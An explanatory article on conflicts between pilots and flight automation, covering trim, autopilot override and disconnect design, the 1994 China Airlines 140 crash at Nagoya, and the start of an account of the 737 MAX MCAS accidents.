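# When Pilots and Flight Automation Fight for Control of an Aircraft

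## How pilots and automation share an aircraft's controls

A control conflict occurs when two controllers, human or automatic, command an aircraft in opposing directions at the same time. The controllers may be a pilot and an autopilot, a pilot and a flight-control computer, or two pilots. Any aircraft with more than one controller has a built-in arbitration rule that determines what the aircraft does when its controllers disagree, even if its designers never stated it as a rule. The rule sometimes fails. The crew and autopilot of China Airlines Flight 140 worked against each other before the aircraft crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. Accidents to other airliners, a naval helicopter and fighters have since involved similar conflicts.

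Many of these conflicts concern pitch, the raising and lowering of the nose, and pitch control happens mostly at the tail.

### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

Most airplanes have a small horizontal wing at the tail, called the stabilizer, with a hinged surface along its rear edge, called the elevator. *Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that when the pilot pulls the control column back, the rear edge of the elevator goes up, the air pushes the tail down, and the nose rises. Pushing the column forward does the reverse. The airplane responds quickly, and the first thing to change is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift until the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from it and much of the lift is lost. Much of the automation that can take control from a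 pilot is designed to keep the wing below the stalling angle.

An airplane will fly hands-off only within a narrow combination of speed, power and attitude. After any change, the pilot has to push or pull on the controls to hold the elevator deflected. Trim removes that force. Small airplanes usually have a trim tab on the elevator, but on most jet transports a motor turns a long screw that tilts the entire stabilizer. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevator, so moving it one degree pitches the nose more than moving the elevator one degree. It also moves slowly, typically at well under a degree per second.

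In ordinary flight, the elevator and stabilizer work together. The elevator makes the correction, and the stabilizer slowly follows until the elevator can return to neutral. However, the mechanism does not guarantee that they will work together. The stabilizer can push the nose up while the elevator holds it down, and the airplane may still fly level. Pilots call this condition out of trim. It leaves them less elevator travel for other corrections, and if the stabilizer moves far enough, even full elevator will not balance it.

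### Four routes from automation to the surfaces

The oldest kind of autopilot moves the pilot's own controls. Its servos, which are small motors, pull on the same linkages as the column, so the column moves while the autopilot flies. A pilot with a hand on the column can feel what the autopilot is doing and push back. The autopilot's pitch and roll targets often come from a flight director, which computes the pitch and roll needed to reach a selected altitude, speed or course. When the flight director is coupled, the aircraft follows these targets automatically. The patent *Fly by wire/fly by light control system with manual override* describes a similar arrangement for an aircraft with no cables between yoke and tail. The autopilot drives one servo at the surface and another at the yoke. If the pilot forces the yoke away from the autopilot's position, the system measures the difference and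 mixes it into the autopilot's command.

Automatic trim is a separate way for automation to control the aircraft, and it is harder to notice. According to *Autopilot, Yaw Damper, and Automatic Trim Operation*, a manual page from the avionics maker Garmin, it issues trim commands to relieve "any sustained effort" on a control axis. This can move the stabilizer a long way without moving the column much, and a trim wheel or an indicator may be the only sign.

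In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers run a program, called the control law, that turns the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. The pilot moves the stick to command something, such as a certain pitch rate, and the control law uses that command and sensor readings to calculate where each surface should go. The FAA notes that any feel in the stick is simulated, because no rod or cable connects it to the surfaces. The control law can therefore move the surfaces in a completely different way from what the pilot intends without the pilot feeling any resistance. Many control laws also include envelope protection, which stops the aircraft from exceeding a set angle, speed or load, whatever the pilot commands.

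Finally, some systems rarely activate, but take control for a few seconds when they do. The stick pusher, common on transport jets, pushes the column forward when the wing nears a stall. Ground-collision avoidance systems on fighters make a larger maneuver to avoid hitting the ground. A pilot may have no experience of such a system until it activates. It may also activate when there is no danger, which is called a nuisance activation.

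One aircraft can have all of these. The authority of each is how far, how fast and how often it may move a control surface. A slow trim motor that can move the stabilizer through its full travel has little authority over one second but a great deal over a minute. How often a system may act is easy to overlook, but a system limited to small movements has large authority if it can repeat them indefinitely.

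### Override, disconnect and mode

Pilots can disconnect an automatic system by switching it off, which leaves them as the only controller. They can also override it by acting against it while it stays engaged, so that the aircraft has two controllers at once. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a circular on how manufacturers can satisfy the US autopilot rule for large airplanes, defines an override as a crew action to "prevent, oppose, or alter" what the system is doing without first disengaging it. The FAA's *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, the US rule for large helicopters, requires that one pilot be able to overpower the system and that each pilot have a means of disengaging it.

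On many aircraft, the autopilot disconnects if the pilot overrides it with enough force. The circular recommends this design and gives 25 pounds of force at the column as a threshold that has worked on some aircraft outside the approach. Someone bumping the column while climbing into the seat should not disconnect the autopilot. The circular also notes that the force needed to disconnect the autopilot may differ from the force needed to move the elevator. If the elevator moves at a lower force, the pilot can move the airplane without disconnecting the autopilot, which keeps working against the pilot.

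A very low threshold would close the band, but it also makes unintended disconnects more likely. In *Electronic Coupled Active Sidesticks in Dual Pilot Helicopters for Instructional Flights*, Sampaio tested a range of settings in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center. The disconnect there separated two electronically linked sticks, an instructor's and a student's, but the trade-off is the same. At 5 to 15 newtons, the sticks disconnected when nobody intended it, and the pilots were confused about whether the sticks were still linked. From 20 newtons upward, only deliberate disconnects occurred, but at 30 and above, the helicopter's lurch on separation became objectionable. The usable range is therefore narrow. It is based on the judgment of a handful of pilots in one simulator, and it would not carry over to an airliner's column, where a 25-pound threshold is about 111 newtons.

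The response to a push can also depend on the automation's mode, a state with its own goal and its own response to the pilot. In go-around mode, the automation climbs the aircraft away from an abandoned landing. The FAA circular allows the force needed to disconnect the autopilot to be higher on some aircraft during approach, landing and go-around than during the rest of the flight, so a push that switches the autopilot off in cruise may leave it engaged near the ground. US regulations require the cockpit to show the current mode, and the position of a selector switch does not meet this requirement. The circular reports that crews under high workload have still missed displayed mode changes in service.

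### When the trim keeps running

Overriding an autopilot is most dangerous when it triggers the automatic trim. Garmin's *Overpowering Autopilot Servos* warns that even a small force on the pitch controls while the autopilot is engaged can make the trim run, and that the trim may reach its stop if the pilot keeps applying force. The trim moves opposite to the pilot's effort, according to Flying's *Autopilot Trim*.

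The reason is that automatic trim keeps moving for as long as the autopilot's servo has to apply force, so its position is the accumulated result of the servo's past effort. Normally the stabilizer takes over the load, the servo stops pushing and the trim stops. But if a pilot is holding the airplane away from the autopilot's target, the servo keeps pushing and the trim keeps moving.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. An autopilot is trying to climb, and the pilot, wanting to stay level, pushes the column forward without disconnecting. Suppose that

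- the trim moves the stabilizer 0.25 degrees nose-up every second while the servo strains;
- one degree of stabilizer needs two degrees of elevator to balance it;
- the elevator can move 15 degrees nose-down from neutral before it reaches its stop.

After *t* seconds the stabilizer has moved 0.25*t* degrees, so the pilot needs 2 × 0.25*t* = 0.5*t* degrees of elevator to keep the nose where it is. After 30 seconds, the pilot needs 15 degrees.

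| Time (seconds) | Stabilizer, nose-up (degrees) | Elevator needed, nose-down (degrees) | Elevator travel left (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |
| 36 | 9 | 18 | none; 3 short |

For half a minute the pilot appears to be in control. The nose stays steady, and the only sign of trouble is that the pilot has to push the column further and further forward to keep it there. Then the nose starts to rise, even though the pilot is holding the column as far forward as it will go.

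Disconnecting the automation stops the stabilizer but does not return it to its earlier position. A pilot who disconnects at 20 seconds must keep holding 10 degrees of elevator while running the trim back, which takes another 20 seconds at the same trim rate. If the pilot let go of the column, the stabilizer would push the nose up as strongly as 10 degrees of elevator. A pilot who disconnects at 36 seconds must run the trim back for 6 seconds before even full elevator can balance it.

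US regulations now state that an autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force. For example, according to the FAA circular, automatic trim should not run to oppose the crew. Under the heading "bark before bite", the circular also recommends an alert when a continued out-of-trim state could cause a jolt at disconnect. The rule goes back in part to the Nagoya accident, which was the main impetus for a study of crews and cockpit automation that the FAA cited in its 2004 Federal Register proposal.

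### Force fight

Engineers used the term "force fight" for opposed control forces well before Nagoya. *Force Sharing in High-Power Parallel Servo-Actuators* (Neal, 1974), a report to NASA from the actuator maker Moog, examined how several hydraulic actuators could share the work of moving one large control surface on the Space Shuttle. It used "force fight" to describe the actuators opposing each other instead of sharing the work.

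A critical control surface has several actuators so that it keeps working after one fails. Each actuator compares the position it should hold with the position its own sensor reports, and pushes to remove the difference. The sensors never agree exactly, so the actuators can push against each other. If one actuator's zero position is slightly to the left of the other's and the surface sits between them, one actuator pushes left and the other pushes right. Designers also want each actuator to be stiff, so that it holds its position under load, but a stiff actuator pushes hard to correct even a small error. Neal showed that any significant mismatch makes the actuators push at full effort. The surface hardly moves, but Zhang and Yuan's *Control strategy of aileron's force-fight* reports that its material fatigues faster and the system wastes power.

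The problem also affects electric actuators. Kowalski, Windelberg and colleagues (2018) point out that electric actuators on large civil aircraft must work together to move certain surfaces, such as ailerons and rudders, so they need a way to stay synchronized. The usual remedy is equalization. In the first version Neal describes, the system compares each actuator's pressure with the average of all of them and shifts that actuator's zero point until the difference nearly disappears. Neal allowed for mismatches of up to a tenth of the actuator's stroke and wanted every actuator's pressure to stay within 150 psi of the average in a 3,000-psi system.

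The term "force fight", first used for actuators, has since been applied to people. Sampaio's requirements for linked sticks, which follow a 2013 industry standard, include a threshold for separating the sticks in a "force fight" between pilots. Mechanically, the term applies equally well to a pilot pushing against an autopilot.

Redundant actuators all receive the same command, so any disagreement among them is an error, and averaging is a reasonable way to reduce it. But averaging can make the actuators agree without making them accurate. In *Robust equalization of multi-lane electromechanical actuators* (2026), Annaz simulated a four-motor drive for a Sea Harrier aileron and found that a biased position sensor left a steady error that equalization alone did not remove. A pilot and an autopilot, unlike redundant actuators, may be trying to do different things. If one is landing and the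 other is climbing away, averaging their commands achieves neither. Sampaio found a similar problem with two pilots. When the simulator averaged their stick positions after a disconnect, they often could not avoid an obstacle or a loss of control. The pilots preferred a rule that gave one seat priority.

Priority also has a weakness, which Neal had already encountered with actuators. Neal rejected a candidate design in which one actuator was the master and the others its slaves, because if the master failed at full deflection, the slaves would follow it and nothing would resist the movement.

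### The main arbitration rules

Aircraft use six main rules to settle control conflicts, often several at once. For example, at least four apply to an Airbus sidestick.

- Disconnect on force. A push or pull above a set threshold switches the autopilot off. On the Airbus stick, according to FlyByWire's *Flightstick and Tiller*, a page from a flight-simulator project, the same force also unlocks the stick from neutral.
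- Last command wins. The most recent input displaces the earlier one. If both Airbus pilots press their takeover buttons, the one who presses last gets priority, according to a description quoted in an online discussion, *Why are Airbus side sticks asynchronus?*
- Priority button. A pilot presses and holds a button that cuts the other pilot's stick out.
- Summed inputs. When both pilots move their sticks at the same time, a dual input, the computer adds the two movements together, up to the most that one stick could command. Full forward and full back add up to nothing.
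- Hard limit. The control law carries out the pilot's command only up to a fixed angle, speed or load, and pushing harder on the stick does not change that.
- Emergency takeover. An automatic system takes the controls when it computes that a stall or a collision is close, flies the recovery, and then gives them back.

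## China Airlines 140 at Nagoya, 1994: pushing against an engaged autopilot

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, crashed beside the runway at Nagoya, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. During the approach, the first officer had been pushing the nose down against an engaged autopilot for half a minute, while the automatic trim moved the stabilizer to its nose-up limit. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). According to a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the FAA (NTSB, 1994), the engines, flight controls and structure had not failed, and the weather played no part.

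### The last 100 seconds

The first officer was flying by hand, with both autopilots off, following the radio beam that marks the normal descent to the runway. At 1114:05 (Universal Time), at about 1,070 feet, he triggered the go lever, which selects go-around mode. The lever sits below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots move it with their fingers in the same direction they pull the thrust lever to reduce thrust. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not establish why he touched it. He may have mistaken it for the button that disconnects the autothrottle, the system that sets engine thrust.

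Thrust rose and the aircraft leveled off at about 1,040 feet, above its proper path. The captain said that the first officer had triggered the go lever, then told him to "disengage it". The first officer pushed the column forward to get back down.

At 1114:18 one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. Neither pilot announced it, and the commission could not determine which of them had done it. They may have hoped to recapture the descent path by engaging the autopilots and selecting land mode, in which the autopilot follows the beam to the runway. But the flight director was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode and commanded a climb. The first officer was already holding the elevator 3.5 degrees nose-down.

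The stabilizer began to move at 1114:20. By 1114:37 it had gone from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, effectively its limit, at about 0.4 degrees per second. Over the same period the first officer moved the elevators from 3.5 to 8.5 degrees nose-down. The stabilizer, counted with the elevators it carries, has about three times their area, so its nose-up effect was overpowering his nose-down input.

At first, the first officer's inputs seemed to work. He was pushing the control column forward and had reduced thrust, and around 1114:26 the aircraft began to descend as he wanted. Then the nose started to rise although he was still pushing. The captain told him to push more and twice pointed out that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but the mode did not change. The crew probably pressed the land-mode button, which does not cancel go-around mode on this aircraft. The pilot has to select both another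 vertical mode and another lateral mode first.

The first officer disconnected the autopilots at 1114:49, after they had been engaged for 31 seconds. Two seconds later he told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." The stabilizer was still where the autopilot had left it, and neither pilot began to move it back. Moving it back 7 degrees at the rate the autopilot had used would have taken another 17 seconds.

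At 1114:57 an automatic protection increased the thrust, and the nose rose further. The captain took over at about 1115:03 and pushed the column to its forward stop, still hoping to land. The aircraft climbed anyway, from a low point about 360 feet above the ground. At 1115:11 he gave up the landing and applied go-around thrust. Nine seconds later the nose was 40 degrees up and the speed had dropped to 115 knots. The pitch peaked at 52.6 degrees, by which time the aircraft had stalled. It fell from about 1,730 feet and hit the ground at 1115:45.

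### What 33 pounds of force did, and where it did nothing

The A300-600 had two arrangements for a pilot who pushed against the autopilot, and they came from different periods of its design.

The older one was a mechanical override. A torque limiter, a coupling that slips under enough load, sat between each autopilot actuator and the controls. A push of about 20 kilograms (44 pounds), or a pull of 46, disconnected the actuator from the elevator and let the pilot move it. When the pilot let go, the actuator reconnected. Airbus's operating manual described this as protection against abnormal autopilot behavior, and an Airbus bulletin added that airworthiness authorities required it. If a failed actuator drives the elevator to its stop, a pilot needs to overpower it at once. But the limiter acted only on the elevator, so the autopilot remained engaged and kept trimming the stabilizer toward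 its own target.

From 1988, Airbus built the aircraft so that 15 kilograms of force on the column, about 33 pounds, switched the autopilot off. A pilot pushing steadily would therefore disconnect the autopilot before reaching the 44 pounds needed to override it. This removed the range of forces that the FAA circular warns about, in which a pilot overrides the autopilot without disconnecting it. However, the disconnect did not work in every mode. In the modes where Airbus left it out, a pilot could still override the autopilot, but no amount of force on the column would switch it off.

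The two investigating bodies describe the exception differently. The NTSB, citing the pilots' manual, said that force on the column could not disconnect the autopilot below 1,500 feet above the ground in land or go-around mode. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission said that force could not disconnect it in go-around mode at any height, or in the final tracking phase of land mode, which begins at 400 feet. Flight 140 was in go-around mode at about 1,040 feet, so on either account the first officer could not have disconnected the autopilots by pushing on the column, however hard he pushed.

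The manual also described a third function with a confusingly similar name, "supervisory override". Airbus meant it to let pilots help with small inputs while the autopilot was capturing the approach beams. The elevator moved in proportion to the pilot's force, and when the pilot stopped pushing or pulling, the autopilot resumed control. The function was not available in go-around mode. The commission thought that experience with it might have led the crew to believe they could override the autopilot throughout an approach. It said the captain's earlier service on Boeing 747s might also have led him to believe this.

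The documents only partly explain why go-around and landing were exempt from the disconnect. Airbus told operators that one advantage of its later software was to avoid unwanted disconnects when a pilot grips the column firmly. It also argued that below 400 feet a pilot would need only slight inputs, so opposing forces should not grow large before touchdown. It is dangerous for an autopilot to disconnect during an automatic landing in fog, but the case for the exemption is much weaker for a go-around begun at 1,000 feet in clear air.

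### Dead trim switches and a silent wheel

A pilot who feels a heavy control column normally uses the trim switch on it. The cockpit recorder picked up the sound of that switch at 1114:20, 1114:34 and 1114:39, while the first officer was pushing, but the switch had no effect. In most modes, the NTSB explained, using it would have disconnected the autopilot. In land and go-around modes it neither disconnected the autopilot nor moved the stabilizer, which left the autopilot in sole control of trim. Neither pilot tried turning the large trim wheels beside the center pedestal by hand, which would have disconnected the autopilot and moved the stabilizer.

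Those wheels were also the main sign that the stabilizer was moving. They had white stripes, but they turned almost silently in a dark cockpit, outside the pilots' normal line of sight. The A300-600 did have a warning sound for a moving stabilizer, called the "whooler", which Airbus originally designed to sound in both manual and automatic flight. When the British aviation authority evaluated the type, it asked for less "excessive operation" of the warning during the flare of automatic landings (the last few seconds, when the nose comes up). Airbus responded by removing the sound whenever the autopilot was in command, not just during the flare. The commission got this history from British investigators.

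The feel of the control column also misled the crew. Taiwan's comments on the draft report point out that the A300's engines hang below the wing, so more thrust pushes the nose up. A pilot who has just triggered the go lever therefore expects the column to feel heavy. The stabilizer would have added to that load, and in the first seconds the first officer could hardly have told the two apart by feel.

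### Alpha floor

Alpha floor, the protection that activated at 1114:57, commands full thrust when the angle of attack passes a set value (11.5 degrees with the flaps in landing position) so that the aircraft accelerates away from a stall. With the stabilizer in a normal position, a pilot can hold the nose down while the speed builds. On Flight 140 the stabilizer was fully nose-up and the elevator was already 9.9 degrees nose-down. The added thrust raised the nose by 9.5 degrees, to 18 degrees, even though the captain briefly reduced thrust.

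The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission identified three ways to bring the nose down at that point: push the column, trim, or reduce thrust. The column was already at its stop. The captain trimmed only in short bursts, which suggests he did not know where the stabilizer was. He recovered 1.4 degrees in the eight seconds after 1115:11, less than half the speed at which the autopilot had moved it nose-up. He would have had to reduce thrust while the aircraft was running out of airspeed. He did pull the thrust levers back at 1115:20, though unevenly, and within seconds one of the pilots had pushed them forward again.

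A second protection, alpha trim, may then have helped. It moves the stabilizer nose-down at high angles of attack, and the stabilizer moved 3.5 degrees in that direction between 1115:21 and 1115:27. The stabilizer then stopped, probably because the airspeed had become too low for the computers to accept the angle-of-attack signal.

### Three earlier warnings

Nagoya was the fourth conflict of this kind in nine years that the commission documented on the A300 and its shorter variant, the A310. The crews survived the first three.

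| Event | How the conflict began | Highest pitch | Lowest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A300-600, March 1985 | Crew believed the autopilot was off and pushed to continue a descent | 24° | 119 knots |
| A300B4, Helsinki, January 1989 | Captain triggered the go levers by accident and pushed to soften the climb | 35.5° | 94 knots |
| A310, Moscow, February 1991 | Crew began a go-around and pushed to limit the pitch-up | 88° | 30 knots |
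| A300-600R, Nagoya, April 1994 | First officer triggered the go lever and pushed to continue the approach | 52.6° | below 75 knots |

An earlier incident at Helsinki closely resembled the Nagoya accident. The captain touched the go levers at 860 feet and pushed against the autopilot while the trim moved the other way. After the autopilot disconnected, both pilots still believed it was engaged. They recovered by winding the trim by hand.

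The Moscow aircraft belonged to the East German airline Interflug. With its stabilizer 12 degrees nose-up and its elevator 14 degrees nose-down, it climbed almost vertically, stalled and dived, then did it again. By the fourth climb it had reached 11,755 feet, giving its crew far more height to recover in than the crew at Nagoya had. The crew still thought the autopilot was on, but it had disconnected during the first climb, when an automatic mode change allowed their push on the controls to disconnect it. They recovered after reducing thrust and unintentionally operating the electric trim.

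Airbus responded to the 1985 incident with the 1988 disconnect. After Helsinki, it added a caution to the A300-600 manual, and after Moscow it sent operators telexes and a bulletin on overriding the autopilot. On 24 June 1993, it issued service bulletin A300-22-6021, which extended the 33-pound disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. The commission concluded that this change would have prevented the out-of-trim state at Nagoya.

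Airbus classed the bulletin as "Recommended", one step below "Mandatory". The bulletin listed the new disconnect under operational benefits and passenger comfort, next to steadier altitude-holding in turbulence, and did not describe the three upsets. It estimated that the work on the aircraft would take an hour and a half.

China Airlines received the bulletin on 29 July 1993 and decided to modify each flight-control computer when it next went away for repair. The airline had sent eight of these computers for repair in 1992, and at that rate the modifications would not have taken long. But none failed between June 1993 and the accident, so none got the new software. The airline's own dates contradict a claim by Taiwan's aviation authority, reported in Flight International, that Airbus had failed to notify its customers of the modification. The commission made a better complaint, that Airbus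 never clearly explained why the change mattered.

### How Boeing and Douglas aircraft differed

The NTSB compared the Airbus arrangement with autopilots on Boeing and Douglas airliners. Those autopilots disconnected in several ways, such as when the pilot applied force to the column, used the trim switch, or commanded a different elevator position from the autopilot. Some aircraft had cutout switches that stopped electric trim when the pilot moved the column the opposite way. MCAS, the automatic trim function on the later Boeing 737 MAX, bypassed this safeguard. Other aircraft blocked nose-up autopilot trim during a go-around or sounded a horn when the stabilizer moved. All these protections worked at any height and in any mode.

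The letter shows that the exception was avoidable, because other manufacturers had certified automatic landing systems without it. It does not list which aircraft had which features or how often their autopilots disconnected by accident, so it does not show whether the American designs' protection made accidental disconnections more common. The NTSB judged that the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the first officer pushed, or if an alert had warned the crew that the stabilizer was moving.

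### Pilot error or design error

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors that caused the accident "as a chain or a combination":

1. The first officer triggered the go lever by accident, and its design contributed.
2. The crew engaged the autopilots in go-around mode and continued the approach.
3. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing despite strong resistance.
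4. The stabilizer moved against the elevators and put the aircraft out of trim.
5. No warning alerted the crew directly to the out-of-trim state.
6. The pilots did not sufficiently understand the mode change or the override, and unclear passages in the Airbus manual contributed.
7. The captain misjudged the situation, took over late and did not act appropriately.
8. Alpha floor pitched the out-of-trim aircraft up, leaving less time and fewer ways to recover.
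9. Both pilots' awareness of the flight conditions was inadequate after the captain took over.
10. The two pilots coordinated poorly.
11. The aircraft did not have the modification in the 1993 bulletin.
12. Airbus had not made the bulletin mandatory, and the French authority had not promptly ordered the change.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, objected to the draft in comments printed with the final report. It argued that basic airmanship on any aircraft requires a crew that does not understand what the autopilot is doing to disconnect it and fly by hand. It also argued that a pilot who feels a heavy column should trim the force away, as student pilots learn in their first hours. The manual had carried a caution about this hazard since 1991, and two China Airlines representatives had attended a 1990 Airbus conference in Cairo that covered it. According to the BEA, the first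 officer had also done a simulator exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around. The bureau rejected the description of the automatic flight system as "complicated", and it opposed adding another alarm because it believed too many alarms harm safety.

The BEA's argument is partly persuasive, since the approach could have continued almost normally if the first officer had pressed the disconnect button in the first few seconds of the conflict. But the training evidence is weaker than the BEA suggested. The commission found a tick beside the exercise on the instructor's sheet, but could not establish how the training had gone. The captain had trained in a different simulator, in Thailand, from an older syllabus without the exercise. French and Taiwanese participants said that this simulator did not reproduce the go-around override.

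The manual's caution not to work against the autopilot was also flawed, because the text just above it presented the override as the pilots' defense against a malfunctioning autopilot. A pilot who suspected a fault could read that text as permission to push against the autopilot.

Taiwan's representative, Lee Wan-Lee, accepted most of the draft but defended the captain. The captain was not touching the controls, so he could not feel the load. He could see the runway, and the aircraft seemed to be heading for it. The trim indicators were unlit, the trim sound was off, and the first officer did not mention the force on the column. In Lee's view, the captain took over as soon as he had evidence of something abnormal. The captain had read the go-around indication aloud more than once, which weakens this defense, but he may not have known that the autopilots were on. Two seconds after they engaged,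 he was telling the first officer to look outside, and then to push. The BEA took this as a sign that the first officer had probably engaged them without telling him.

The earlier incidents are the strongest evidence against blaming the crash on pilot error alone. Four crews made the same mistake, and several of their members had the same false belief about whether the autopilot was on. Each earlier incident can be partly explained by its own circumstances. The BEA noted that the Helsinki captain was ill, and that the Moscow pilots had previously flown only the Ilyushin 18, with a crew of at least four. The first officer at Nagoya eventually followed the standard advice and disconnected the autopilot, but by then that was not enough to prevent the crash.

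### From recommendation to rule

On 3 May 1994, after the crash, Taiwan ordered the modification that China Airlines had put off. The airline finished it about four months later, on 7 September. Although the BEA criticized the crew, it also recommended in June that the autopilot should disconnect when a pilot overrides it in land or go-around mode. In August, the French authority made the 1993 bulletin compulsory and gave operators 24 months to comply. The FAA's directive, which took effect on 2 November, gave US operators 60 days.

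The NTSB wanted more than the bulletin provided. Its letter of 31 August 1994 made three recommendations, numbered A-94-164 to A-94-166:

- immediate and recurrent training on the danger of opposing the autopilot in land or go-around mode;
- an autopilot that disconnects on a set pilot input at any height and in any mode;
- an alert whenever the stabilizer is moving, whatever is moving it.

The second concerned the last 400 feet, where the new software still ignored force on the column. Flight 140 was descending at 1,000 feet per minute when its stabilizer reached the limit. At that rate, the last 400 feet would take 24 seconds, and the stabilizer had needed only 17 to reach its limit, which suggests that more could go wrong so close to touchdown than Airbus believed. The BEA said in its comments that a further French directive would cover heights below 400 feet.

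An incident at Paris Orly in September 1994 showed that the alert might not prevent a stall. An A310 crew, flying by hand, exceeded a flap speed limit, and the automation changed mode and added thrust. One pilot ran the trim nose-up for about ten seconds while the elevator moved nose-down. The whooler sounded throughout, but the nose still rose to 59 degrees, and the aircraft stalled before the crew recovered at 830 feet. No autopilot was engaged, so one designed to disconnect when a pilot pushed against it would not have helped either.

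In 2006, the FAA made a wider change by rewriting its autopilot rule for large airplanes, 14 CFR 25.1329. Under paragraph (l), an autopilot must not become a possible danger when the crew overrides it by pushing or pulling on the flight controls. Paragraph (m) sets the same condition for automatic thrust when the crew overrides the thrust levers, and paragraph (i) requires a design that will "minimize flightcrew errors and confusion". Europe's certification specification, CS 25.1329, has a parallel requirement on override. Neither covers helicopters, such as the Canadian Cyclone whose crew overrode a coupled flight director in 2020.

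Paragraph (l) prescribes a result and leaves the mechanism to the manufacturer. A torque limiter like the A300's could still comply if the trim does not run against a pilot who is overriding the autopilot. The FAA's circular still accepts a higher disconnect force near the ground, so a manufacturer can make the autopilot harder to disconnect there by pushing on the controls. But the manufacturer must now show that the stabilizer will not end up trimmed against a crew pushing with less than that force.

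## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: automatic trim that kept coming back

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 11 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, false data from one angle-of-attack sensor set off an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the stabilizer nose-down. MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed against it, but it started again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch. At Nagoya, by contrast, the trim had run in one direction until it reached its limit.

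### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020), the new engines make the control column lighter to pull than US regulations allow when the aircraft is near a stall or in a hard turn. Airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, but the MAX still had to meet the rule.

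Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to the 737's Speed Trim System, which already moved the stabilizer during manual flight. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, it moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep raising the nose. When the angle of attack came back down, MCAS returned the stabilizer to where it had been. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* on Lion Air 610 by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT (2019), Boeing also intended MCAS to make the MAX handle so much like the 737 NG that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

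MCAS was therefore designed to put the airplane slightly out of trim to make the column feel heavy. This is harmless if the angle of attack really is high and the stabilizer does not move far, but neither condition held on Lion Air 610.

### One sensor and four times the authority

The MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the vane on its own side, even if the other vane gave a completely different reading. When investigators introduced a fault in the right vane in Boeing's simulator while the left computer was running MCAS, they expected no false MCAS activations, although the left column's stall warning still went off.

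The left vane on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Engineers in Denpasar had fitted the left vane, a used part, the day before the accident. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it the year before. The investigators showed that both of the vane's internal sensors could acquire the same error if a technician left a switch on the test equipment in its "relative" position, and that the final tests would not detect it. The check that engineers should make after fitting a vane would have caught the error. The engineer in Denpasar did not write down the readings, and the photographs he later supplied as evidence of the check showed a different aircraft.

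A cockpit message, AOA DISAGREE, should have appeared when the two vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Boeing had meant it to be standard, but the software showed it only to airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About a fifth of airlines had bought it, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

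Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. In the original 2012 design, one activation could move it up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to improve the airplane's behavior near a stall at low speed. The air pushes less strongly on the tail at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move further for the same effect, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. That is about a seventh of the stabilizer's full range, and moving that far at 0.27 degrees per second takes a little over nine seconds.

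Boeing reassessed the hazard of a false activation and left its rating unchanged. It reasoned that the worst case was at high speed, where the limit had risen only from 0.6 to 0.65 degrees. The Indonesian report is inconsistent about whether anyone had flown the 2.5-degree case in the simulator. According to one passage, Boeing evaluated it there and rated it "Minor", but according to another, no simulator test let the stabilizer travel the full 2.5 degrees.

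### Why pulling the column did not stop it

All 737s have column cutout switches of the kind the NTSB had pointed to after Nagoya. These switches stop nose-down trim when the pilot pulls back on the column, but MCAS was meant to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back. Boeing therefore modified the switch module on the first officer's side so that pulling back did not interrupt the trim while MCAS was active. Pulling back still stopped any other unwanted nose-down trim, and a pilot used to earlier 737s could reasonably have expected it to stop MCAS too.

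Pressing the electric trim switches on the control wheel overrode MCAS at once, but only while the pilot held them. The two stabilizer cutout switches beside the thrust levers stopped it for good by cutting power to the trim motor, but the pilots' own electric trim used the same motor, so they were left with only the large hand-turned trim wheels. No switch turned off MCAS alone. Extending the flaps also disabled it, but pilots had no way of knowing this because neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS.

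### The five-second reset

When a pilot used the electric trim, MCAS reset. If the angle of attack still appeared too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. Boeing had assumed that a pilot who touched the trim switch would keep trimming until the airplane was back in balance. Each activation would then start from the same trim position, and repeated activations could not add up to more than the 2.5-degree limit.

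Each time MCAS activated, it moved the stabilizer by a set amount, 2.5 degrees, from its current position. If the pilot had only partly undone the last activation, the next one added to what was left.

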